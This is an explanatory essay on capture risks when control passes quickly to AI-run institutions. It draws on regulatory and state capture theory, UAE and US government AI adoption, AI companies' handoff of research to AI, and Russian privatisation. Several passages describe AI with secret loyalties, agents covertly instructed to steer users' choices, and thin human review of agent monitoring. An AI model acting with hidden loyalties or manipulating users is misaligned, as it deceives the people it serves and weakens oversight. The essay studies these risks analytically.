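# Capture risks when control passes quickly to AI-run institutions

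## What is capture, and what does it mean to hand control to an AI-run institution?

Capture occurs when a narrow group steers an institution, or a change in who controls it, for its own benefit and at the public's expense. An industry may win over the agency that oversees it, or a few businessmen may help write the law under which they later buy state factories. Some of the best-known cases followed a fast transfer of control, which is a change in who decides how to run an asset, a market or a public function. Post-communist governments sold or gave away thousands of firms within a few years, and other governments have deregulated whole industries at once. Companies and public agencies have now begun to delegate decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which could become another transfer of this kind. All of these changes raise the question of who ends up with control when it moves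 quickly.

### Regulatory capture and state capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The classic account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public.

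The argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. Firms can use that power in four ways, by seeking subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, or official price-fixing. Barriers are often worth more to them than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found half that sum in cash equally attractive, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one.

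Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a lot at stake. As Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and political scientists and historians had described captured agencies before 1971. They also find his evidence thin. Stigler showed that in the early 1930s American states with longer rail hauls set looser weight limits on trucks, and took this as a sign of the railways' influence, since trucks threatened them mainly on short routes. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. The theory also fits poorly with what happened in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural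 gas, removing the barriers that Stigler had thought industries would seek and keep.

The dispute over the trucks matters for every case of alleged capture because it concerns what counts as proof. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) takes up a stricter test from the scholars Carpenter and Moss. They count regulation as captured only if it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest, and the industry's own intent and action caused this. Showing that someone benefited from a policy is not enough, because a policy can enrich someone by accident or because its designers were incompetent. Likewise, a large fortune made from privatisation shows who gained, but not whether the new owner shaped the terms.

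State capture is broader. The term took hold around 2000 in work on the formerly communist countries, when the World Bank (2000), presenting its report *Anticorruption in Transition*, distinguished two kinds of corruption. State capture corrupts the making of laws, regulations and policies, as when a company pays legislators to rewrite a rule. Administrative corruption affects how officials apply existing rules, as when a driver pays a policeman to waive a fine. A large company that bribes a politician for an exemption also commits administrative corruption. Hellman and Kaufmann, who originated the concept of state capture, explain in *State Capture in Transition*, a later submission to a South African inquiry, that the distinction doesn't depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official.

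The original research, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), drew on a survey of firms and added a third category, "influence", for firms that shape the rules without paying anyone. Large, older firms with formal ties to the state tended to inherit influence, while newcomers turned to payment instead. Hellman and Kaufmann stress that capture can be lawful, since people who write the rules can write them to permit their own conduct, so the categories do not separate legal from illegal behaviour. Their *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (2001) opens with a remark by Vladimir Putin to Russia's business leaders: "you have yourselves formed this very state".

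That early work treated private firms as the captors and officials as the people they bought. Kaufmann (2024) notes in *State Capture Matters* that scholars, especially political scientists, later came to count state leaders, politicians and parties as captors too. Dávid-Barrett cites Hungary under Viktor Orbán as a case of capture driven by politicians. In South Africa, a business family, the Guptas, captured parts of the state with the help of President Jacob Zuma, who by this account wanted protection from prosecution. In Russia, businessmen first captured the privatisation process, and Putin then used political power to decide which of them would keep the proceeds. Dávid-Barrett also extends the concept beyond lawmaking to include appointing allies to apply the law and weakening the courts, auditors and media that might object.

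*State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025) defines capture in the wider sense, as individuals or groups gaining so much influence over state institutions that the institutions exercise public power for private interests and against the public interest. The captors may be inside the state, outside it, or both. This definition is more useful for AI than a narrower one, because the official who commissions a system may be as well placed to capture an institution as the company that supplies it. But Saunders and Malone concede that suspicious conduct is often hard to distinguish from robust party politics or ordinary commercial ambition, so a broad definition makes the test of intent and action more important.

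### Transfers of control and insiders

People who gain from a transfer of control are often insiders, meaning people whose position, information, contacts or cash gives them an advantage before it begins. The literature on privatisation mostly uses the word more narrowly. In the World Bank's *World Development Report 1996*, insiders are the managers and other employees of the firm being sold. The wider sense also includes a banker with ready money in a country where few people have any, or an official who knows the terms of an auction before the public does.

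Control can move in several ways, and what changes hands differs from one to the next.

| Form of transfer | What changes hands |
|---|---|
| Sale | Ownership goes to a buyer for cash, along with the right to appoint and dismiss managers. |
| Voucher privatisation | Citizens receive certificates and exchange them for shares in state firms. |
| Insider buyout | Ownership goes to a firm's managers and workers, usually at a low price. |
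| Deregulation | Decisions about prices and entry move from a regulator to firms, while ownership stays where it was. |
| Administrative delegation | The work of deciding cases moves to a contractor, another agency or an AI system, while legal responsibility stays put. |

In any of these, whoever holds title may not have control. A USAID review of privatisation research credits Boycko and colleagues, who studied the Russian programme, with separating control over productive assets from the right to the profits. The distinction mattered in voucher programmes. In the Czech Republic, according to the World Bank report, more than two-thirds of voucher holders handed their vouchers to investment funds, and the ten largest funds gathered over 40 percent of all vouchers. This let a small number of fund managers vote the shares, even though the vouchers had gone to ordinary citizens. Mongolia banned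 such funds and ended up with heavy insider ownership instead. An equal initial distribution is therefore a fairly poor guide to who will make the decisions some years later.

### AI-run institutions

Administrative delegation is the form of handover that matters most for AI, and it can happen without any sale, statute or announcement. An AI-run institution is a firm, agency or market in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, regardless of how much formal authority humans keep. The definition doesn't depend on formal authority because that is the part least likely to change.

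*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the entity that sets the goals, which may be a person or group, from the system the entity uses to reach them. The system must sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene, in a continuing loop. The entity must be able to change the goals later. Control is also relative. One group may have it while another has lost it, and a group may lose control over details but keep it over larger aims.

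An imaginary benefits office has the legal authority to decide who receives support, and its director signs the annual report. In practice, an AI system reads each application, checks it against tax records, sets the payment and writes the letter. Whether this office is AI-run, and who controls it, depends on three questions.

The system decides nearly every case, but somebody chose its instructions, such as how much missing paperwork counts as a sign of fraud. If the agency wrote those instructions and can rewrite them, it still sets the goals. But if the supplier wrote them and the agency has never read them, a good deal of public policy has moved to a company without anyone voting on it. The distinction between making a rule and applying it is also less clear here, because whoever adjusts the fraud threshold changes the rule for every claimant at once, even though the statute stays the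 same.

The legal right to reverse any decision gives a caseworker little control if they have two minutes for each file and cannot see why the system refused a claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes administrative automation as removing human discretion from government, with systems processing large numbers of regulatory decisions without meaningful oversight. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes one remedy, a sunset clause on AI decision-making authority, so that the delegation lapses unless somebody renews it.

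Supplier lock-in is dependence on one provider that has become too costly or slow to leave. An agency may own its records and still be locked in if no other system can read them and the staff who once did the work have gone. A supplier whose customer cannot leave can raise its price. It can also resist an audit or press for rules that suit it, and then an ordinary procurement problem begins to look like capture. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes public AI infrastructure so that states have their own capabilities and need not depend entirely on systems that companies control.

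### Capture by people and loss of control to AI

Capture can happen without misalignment, the danger that much of the literature on AI risk deals with. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, and in the severe version humans can no longer correct or stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can alter the balance of power among people even when it behaves as its operators intend. The benefits office could follow its instructions perfectly and still serve a narrow group, if that group wrote them.

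Success in aligning AI can even increase the risk of capture. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that fully aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would pursue human goals, without settling whose, and that some humans would then hold an unparalleled concentration of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated bureaucracies among the mechanisms that could concentrate power, in the extreme case in a single country, company or person.

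Some cases are hard to classify. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on AI with secret loyalties, which would appear to put the law and the public good first while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. Such a system would look misaligned to everyone outside the group, but it is still capture, because people planted the hidden aim and benefit from it. Dependence is harder. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts a deliberate seizure of power by a small group with an unintentional one, in which governments come to rely on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. By the test of intent and action, such reliance creates a risk of capture, and becomes capture only when somebody exploits it.

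Chin and colleagues would call many of these outcomes a loss of control as well, since in their framework people can lose control without any AI gaining it. That usage is coherent, but it groups losing out to a minister or a supplier with losing out to a machine, and the two need different remedies. A misaligned system calls for technical work on the system, while a captor has interests to protect and can use allies and lawyers to resist a remedy. The subject from here on is capture by people.

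### Why the evidence is historical

Few AI-run institutions exist yet, and none has run long enough to show who gains from them over a decade or two. However, there is a long record of other kinds of fast transfer. Some 27 countries emerged from the Soviet bloc and left central planning at roughly the same time, and researchers can compare their different methods and results. Hellman and Kaufmann thought these countries were particularly vulnerable to capture because they were redistributing property and rewriting the basic rules of their markets simultaneously. Ismail (2025), in *Varieties of state capture*, likewise argues that rapid privatisation combined with new legislation let business elites help shape the laws that would govern their own new companies. An agency that adopts an AI system before anyone has settled the rules on audit and appeal is in a comparable position. Saunders and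 Malone say that most forms of state capture build up gradually, and advise dealing with them before they become established. A fast transfer leaves less time to do so. But an agency may find a transfer easier to reverse than a government that has sold a factory, since it can in principle cancel a software contract, provided it has kept the staff and records to manage without the software.

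## How far and how fast is control passing to AI systems now?

Governments have announced far more delegation to AI than they have carried out, while AI companies have handed AI a large part of their own research in under a year. The United Arab Emirates has set a national target with a deadline. US federal agencies have no such target, but some already use AI to draft rules.

### The United Arab Emirates

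In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that the government would use agentic AI to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps on their own, such as checking a claim, asking for a missing document and issuing a decision. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that Sheikh Mohammed described AI as an executive partner in government operations.

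By the end of November 2026, the UAE government had mostly done preparatory work. ANI's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August that launched the project's strategic track. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and endorsed the launch of FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI among them.

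The rest of the UAE government's plan is still a target. The government wants to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time its operations take by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 percent. The last figure means little until someone explains how it will be measured. An assistant called Mira, through which people will use government services, is due in March 2027. Neither Gokulan nor Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, says how many services agents already run, so it is hard to tell how far the government has progressed.

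The main target is also loosely worded. Ata describes it as moving half of operations, procedures and services to models "supported by" agentic AI, which could include an office where an agent drafts letters and a clerk decides every case. The government could meet that version of the target without giving up much control. Faisal writes of running half the government on agents, which would be a much larger change.

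Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud, which are partners in the platform, are also among the nine companies that will train federal staff to use agentic AI. This is fairly ordinary in government IT and does not meet the test of intent and action for capture. But officials who learn a technology from one supplier may find it harder to judge a rival's product. The strategy provides some protection against dependence by requiring at least 90 percent of the agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure. That should keep data under the state's control, though it does not rule out supplier lock-in.

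The UAE Cabinet made Mira the unified and exclusive platform for government services, according to Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026). If "exclusive" is meant literally, a resident whom the system treats badly will have no other official channel.

### US federal agencies

The extent of AI use in the US government is harder to see. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that agencies' use of AI to draft regulations is "no longer hypothetical". She accepts that AI can legitimately help, but she is concerned that agencies do not acknowledge which rules they used it for. Courts review federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make them. Anyone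 who wants to challenge a rule over improper AI use must first know that the agency used AI, but the agency does not tell them and they cannot reliably detect it in the text.

Much of the concern is about deregulation, which the Trump administration is pursuing aggressively. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports fears that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. AI could also speed up deregulation itself. If an agency drafts repeals many times faster, people who might object have far more to read in the same period, and companies with large legal departments will cope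 with this better than most.

In Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to follow the usual advice to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. He said "we just don't have the resources anymore", so the tools would have to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He did not argue that the systems had become reliable enough to work alone.

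Rojas would still give agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where the department had analysed its networks and had a sound risk management framework. He also called for regulation of AI companies. He was speaking as an IT official and was not discussing who should receive farm payments. By contrast, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favours keeping humans in the loop.

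Cutting staff before building oversight is a choice, even if nobody thought of it as one. A department that wants to automate a task can first run the system alongside its existing staff and compare the results to find out where the system fails. It can then set up records and a way to appeal, and only after that decide how many people it can spare. If it cuts the staff first, it loses the people who could have made the comparison and much of the knowledge of how to do the job without the software, so a budget decision ends up making human review look impossible.

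Agencies have an incentive to cut staff before they build controls on AI. The savings appear in the current budget, while the errors appear later and often affect people outside the agency. The department also becomes more dependent on its suppliers, and Rojas expects vendors to "really up their game" in the tools they sell to it. The National Institutes of Health is trying to build the controls earlier. Joe Croghan, an NIH official, said that applying policies and data rules to AI systems later would be "like herding cats", so the agency is setting up the means to do it now.

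### AI companies

AI companies have gone further than either government, and they say so openly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". The most detailed outside account is by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has also tested the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. They call the process handoff and divide it into three parts:

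- **Work**, such as writing research code or preparing training data.
- **Review**, in which agents monitor and check what other agents do.
- **Decisions**, such as which questions to investigate and whether to release a model.

These figures come from work mainly concerned with the risk that companies will hand control to a misaligned AI. They are also useful for thinking about capture, because they show how many people still have a say in the process.

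The handover to AI systems has gone furthest in work. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and about 30,000 agents do research and engineering there at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues also point to the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. This figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the "AI leads" level, agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. At the level below, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the task under close direction. People are absent only at the top level, where Anthropic placed none of the work it measured.

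One reason for some caution about the number is that Anthropic used its own model to grade how much work that model does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The scale can also exaggerate the speed of change. If many tasks were just short of "AI leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to that level within a few months.

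OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, and finds a less dramatic rise. In October 2026 they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). How much of the research process can be delegated also depends on the type of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

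METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks AI contributed mainly by helping researchers rather than replacing them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That may well be true, but it means the public can't examine much of the evidence behind METR's judgement.

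People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be some 50 to 100 million a week, of which people review 0.0001 percent or less. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 company post that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions went to a person. IT之家 reports the same weekly counts for Anthropic, but the percentages are Apollo's own calculations.

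These percentages cover only dedicated safety review, and in Anthropic's case only its most-used internal platform. They do not count a researcher who asks an agent for an experiment and then reads the results. A low share need not be dangerous if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases, but nobody has shown publicly that the whole process of flagging, summarising and reviewing cases works. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises the flagged cases and people review them, and monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Ordinary review by colleagues is a weak safeguard because, as one of Anthropic's safety documents acknowledges, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

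Even a successful review can be slow compared with how fast an agent acts. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their summary of how far decisions have passed to AI. They take the 26 percent figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing off important decisions such as safety assessments and deployment, but Anthropic defines "leads" to include human approval of the output. Later in their paper, they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff and say that people still set the broad direction and control the most consequential choices. OpenAI likewise says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Pistillo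 and colleagues also write that companies expect a complete handoff, with no human involved, in 2027 or 2028. One of the two sources they cite is the same OpenAI publication, but in it OpenAI's aim for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

Smaller decisions have begun to pass to AI systems, however. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. There is also constant pressure to hand over more. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. People are therefore still involved, but a company in a race could obviously save time by cutting that wait.

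### Assistance, execution and authority

These cases are easier to compare on a three-step scale. In assistance, a person does the task and uses AI for parts of it. In execution under review, the AI system does the task, and a person can reject the result before it takes effect. In real decision authority, the system's choice takes effect and stands unless someone notices and reverses it. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but the system could be at any of the three steps.

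| Case | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE federal government | Mostly preparation. The stated ambition includes a role for AI in decisions, but the target could be met with assistance alone. |
| US rulemaking | Assistance with drafting, to an undisclosed extent. Officials still issue the rules. |
| US Agriculture Department IT | One official proposes going beyond execution under review, to agents that act first and report afterwards. |
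| Research at Anthropic and OpenAI | Largely assistance and execution under review, with some authority over the design of experiments. People keep the decisions on release. |

A case can move from the second step to the third without any formal change, as with the caseworker who has two minutes for each file. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86 percent of the time. Showing how far the agents changed anyone's mind requires a comparison with people whose agents had no such assignment. But if the effect is large, whoever writes an agent's instructions could determine a decision that somebody else signs.

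## How did a small group come to own much of Russia's industry?

*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) reports that 22 private business groups controlled about 40 percent of sales and employment in a sample of some 1,700 large Russian firms in the summer of 2003. In 1987 the state had owned nearly all of Russian industry. Managers and officials began taking assets out of state organisations in the late 1980s, and insiders at most firms gained a majority of the shares in the voucher programme of 1992 to 1994. In 1995 and 1996 a few bankers acquired some of the largest oil and metals companies through rigged auctions. The new owners spent the next few years pushing out other shareholders, and in 2003 the state began to take some of the companies back.

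### Before any official sale

Two Soviet laws gave managers their first opportunity. The 1987 law on state enterprises reduced the ministries' control over factory directors and gave the directors more say over what they made, whom they sold to and how they spent the proceeds. The 1988 law on cooperatives legalised small private businesses, which could charge whatever buyers would pay, while official prices for most goods stayed low.

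A factory director could exploit the gap between official and private prices. Suppose the factory made metal with an official price of 100 rubles a tonne, and private buyers would pay 500. The director could help friends or relatives set up a cooperative, sell it the metal at the official price, and share the 400-ruble difference when the cooperative resold it. The state still owned the factory, but much of the income from it went to the director and the cooperative's owners.

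Many of the younger oligarchs started out in this kind of trade. In Russia, an "oligarch" is a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics, and Guriev and Rachinsky use the word without moral judgement. By the time official privatisation began in 1992, most of these men owned a trading company, a bank or an investment fund, so they had money when hardly anyone else did. The older oligarchs had generally managed the enterprises or worked in the agencies that supervised them.

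*The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (Solnick 1996) compares what happened inside Soviet organisations to a bank run. Depositors leave their money in a bank as long as they believe others will, but once some withdraw it, the rest have good reason to hurry. In the Soviet case, the depositors were local officials and the deposits were the buildings, equipment and bank accounts in their care. An official who saw a colleague take assets without punishment learned that Moscow was no longer enforcing its rules and that the organisation might not last, in which case anyone who stayed loyal would end up with nothing. China's central authorities gave local officials even more autonomy, but they kept monitoring them and maintained a reputation for punishing offenders.

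Solnick's evidence includes the Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league. In 1987 its leaders began to give local branches control over their own budgets, starting with an experiment in 56 large branches. By 1989 each level's finances were almost completely separate. Komsomol bodies invested in commercial ventures, and one of these, Menatep, grew into a large bank. The league's head told Solnick in March 1991 that any republic's branch that seceded would have no claim on the centre's investments in banks and companies. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian branches had closed or broken away. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a former Komsomol official who ran Menatep, used the bank to acquire the oil company Yukos in 1995.

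Senior officials reorganised whole industries in ways that later benefited them. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the last Soviet gas minister, combined the country's gas fields, plants and pipelines into one company, Gazprom, and later oversaw its privatisation as prime minister. Vagit Alekperov, the last acting oil minister, assembled LUKoil from some of the best oil fields and refineries, then left government to become its president. Solnick's *Stealing the State* describes officials seizing the assets they were supposed to manage. When the Russian government began to privatise, it therefore had to deal with directors who were already in control.

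### Vouchers and the insiders' majority

From October 1992 the government gave every citizen who wanted one a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. The holder could exchange it for shares in a state firm, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, wanted to privatise state property before opponents could stop him, and many reformers did not think it mattered much who received it first. According to an essay in the American magazine Reason (1998), they reasoned that any owner would want to make a firm more valuable, and that an owner who could not run it would hire someone who could, or sell it. This assumes that an owner makes more money by improving a firm than by stripping its assets.

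Before the public could bid, employees of most medium-sized and large firms chose among three options:

- **Option 1.** Workers received 25 percent of the shares free, but without votes, and could buy another 10 percent at a discount. Senior managers could buy 5 percent.
- **Option 2.** Managers and workers together could buy 51 percent of the voting shares, at 1.7 times the firm's book value.
- **Option 3.** A group of managers who promised to restructure the firm could buy a large block cheaply. Very few firms used it.

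Nearly three-quarters of firms chose the second option. The price was much lower than it sounds because it was based on book values from mid-1992. Reason's *Lost in Transition* (2021) puts inflation at about 2,000 percent that year and 1,000 percent the next, so a price fixed in rubles soon became trivial. After privatisation, insiders held roughly two-thirds of the shares in a typical firm.

The generous terms were a political concession to directors, because the government was too weak to dismiss thousands of them and needed their cooperation. Solnick describes how policymakers expanded the opportunities for management buyouts. Workers held more of the insiders' shares than managers did, but a worker who voted against the director risked losing their job. Managers could also buy shares from employees who needed cash.

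Outsiders used their vouchers to bid for what remained. Inflation had wiped out most people's savings, so many sold their vouchers for whatever they could get, and people with money bought them in bulk. Kakha Bendukidze, who had no position in industry or government, gathered enough vouchers to buy control of the heavy-machinery maker Uralmash at a fraction of its later price. Guriev and Rachinsky consider his company something of a success because it grew into an engineering group that could compete abroad.

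Other citizens gave their vouchers to funds. Czech funds gained a great deal of control this way, but Russian funds usually did not. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 Russian funds, which represented 69 percent of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 firms. Insiders dominated these firms, so the funds, and the citizens who owned small shares of them, had relatively little influence on how the firms were run.

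At Gazprom the insiders also ran the sale. The government gave away about 59 percent of the company for vouchers. Ten percent went to Gazprom itself, which later sold the shares very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its executives. Another 15 percent went to workers. Gazprom ran the auctions for the remaining 34 percent. Its chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, then obtained the right to manage the state's remaining shares, and wrote the rules so that the board, of which he was a member, could replace him only by unanimous vote.

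*Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000) traces much of the later trouble to two initial conditions. Insiders received too many of the shares, which was a direct result of the options, and the boundaries Soviet planners had drawn between firms often made little economic sense.

### Loans for shares

In 1995 the state still held large stakes in oil and metals companies, and it badly needed money. The budget assumed about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year, but by September the government had raised only $36 million. Parliament had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. A presidential election was due in June 1996, and many expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to beat Boris Yeltsin.

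Vladimir Potanin, a 34-year-old banker, suggested that the government borrow against the shares instead of selling them. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) explains that bidders competed for the right to lend to the state, and the winner held a block of a company's shares as security and managed them during the loan. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government borrowed about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies and did not repay. The lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves.

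They could do so because they also ran the auctions. The bank in charge could set conditions that only the intended winner would meet, or reject a rival over its paperwork. Winning bids were often only slightly above the starting price. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope in public to show that he had offered tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's pension fund won.

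Prisoners in Stalin's labour camps built Norilsk Nickel in the Arctic, on some of the world's richest nickel deposits. In November 1995 Potanin's bank ran the auction for 38 percent of the company and won it by lending the state $170.1 million. Reason reports that a rival Russian bidder was willing to offer twice as much and that the rules excluded foreigners. Potanin's side later bought the shares, bringing the total the state received to $230.2 million.

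At October 1995 share prices the stake was worth $263.6 million, so Potanin paid 13 percent less than market value. That was a good price, but hardly a scandalous one. However, the rival offered well above market value. A large block may be worth more than its share price suggests because it lets the owner replace the managers. If the offer was real, the state lost much more than 13 percent, but Treisman cautions that some disqualified bidders may not have had the cash they promised.

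The timing of the loans helped Yeltsin. The banks lent before the election but could sell the shares only after it, and Zyuganov would probably have cancelled the deals, so the banks had a strong reason to campaign against him. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister who criticised the auctions, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme, but this is doubtful because businessmen had plenty of other reasons to fear the Communists. Vladimir Gusinsky, for example, won nothing in loans for shares but still used his television network to support Yeltsin.

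It is harder to explain why the government did not repay the loans once Yeltsin had won. Some of the shares had risen considerably, so it could have borrowed or raised $800 million, reclaimed the shares and resold them for more. Treisman guesses that the reformers were too preoccupied with Yeltsin's heart condition to start a fight with the banks. He notes that no specific allegation of a bribe for the original deals has surfaced, even though two of the oligarchs later used their media against the officials involved. Potanin had meanwhile joined the government as a deputy prime minister.

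The loans-for-shares scheme comes closer than the voucher programme to meeting the strict test of capture, which requires intent and action by the people who benefit. A banker devised the policy, and his bank then ran an auction, won it and sold itself the shares. The government had motives of its own, but it let people who stood to gain from a low price make the decisions that determined it.

### Who gained most from the auctions?

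Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt, but argues that most writers have exaggerated their importance. The 12 stakes were worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion at the time, no more than a tenth of a very small stock market. The Gazprom shares the government gave away for vouchers were worth more, about $2.5 billion, and at least $1 billion of that went to the company's managers and workers. He also finds that the largest discounts in loans for shares went to "red directors", the Soviet-era managers who used the scheme to buy shares in companies they already ran.

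| Stake | Winner | State received ($m) | Market value, Oct 1995 ($m) | Discount at 1995 prices | Discount at Aug–Sep 1996 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos, 45% | Khodorkovsky | 159.8 | 290.5 | 45% | 46% |
| Sibneft, 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 107.3 | 128.1 | 16% | 53% |
| Norilsk Nickel, 38% | Potanin | 230.2 | 263.6 | 13% | 28% |
| LUKoil, 5% | Its managers | 41.0 | 383.0 | 89% | 88% |
| Surgutneftegaz, 40% | Its managers | 88.3 | 288.3 | 69% | 89% |

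At 1995 prices, the managers of the two oil companies at the bottom of the table gained $542 million, and the three bankers gained $185 million. But the table leaves out another oil company, Sidanko, because it had no share price. The winning bidder, also one of the oligarchs, paid $130 million for a 51 percent stake that Treisman thinks was probably worth $200 million to $400 million. Including it would raise the bankers' gain to between $255 million and $455 million. The buyer of the Surgutneftegaz stake also had to pay off $227 million of the company's tax debts. If all of that counts as part of the price, the managers' gain falls to about $315 million. Either group may therefore have gained more from these auctions, although the case of Gazprom still supports Treisman's wider point that Soviet-era managers did best out of privatisation as a whole.

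Treisman also compares the discounts with those in other countries, where governments selling shares in state companies typically priced them about 34 percent below their market price after the first day of trading. By that standard, the discounts for Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel were ordinary, and the one for Yukos was not extreme. But the discount in each Russian sale went to one buyer, who often controlled the auction, rather than being spread among many investors as in an ordinary share offering.

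The bankers took real risks. Potanin put Norilsk's debts at $2 billion, and Khodorkovsky put those of Yukos at $3 billion. Berezovsky looked for Western partners to bid for Sibneft and found none. According to one of his associates, the investor George Soros told him that the Communists would win and that he would lose everything. Yukos and Norilsk Nickel were both worth less on the stock market at the end of 1999 than in October 1995. Estimates that treat the companies' later values as the sum stolen in 1995 also include the effect of a long rise in commodity prices.

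Most rich Russians did not get rich through loans for shares. Only eight of the 87 Russians on *Forbes* magazine's 2008 list of billionaires had taken part, but participants held a large share of the wealth. In Guriev and Rachinsky's figures for spring 2004, the three richest of the 22 groups were the owners of Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel, who had about $48 billion of the groups' combined $110 billion. Much of that came from what happened to the companies after the auctions, but without the auctions these particular men might not have owned them.

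### What the new owners did with the companies

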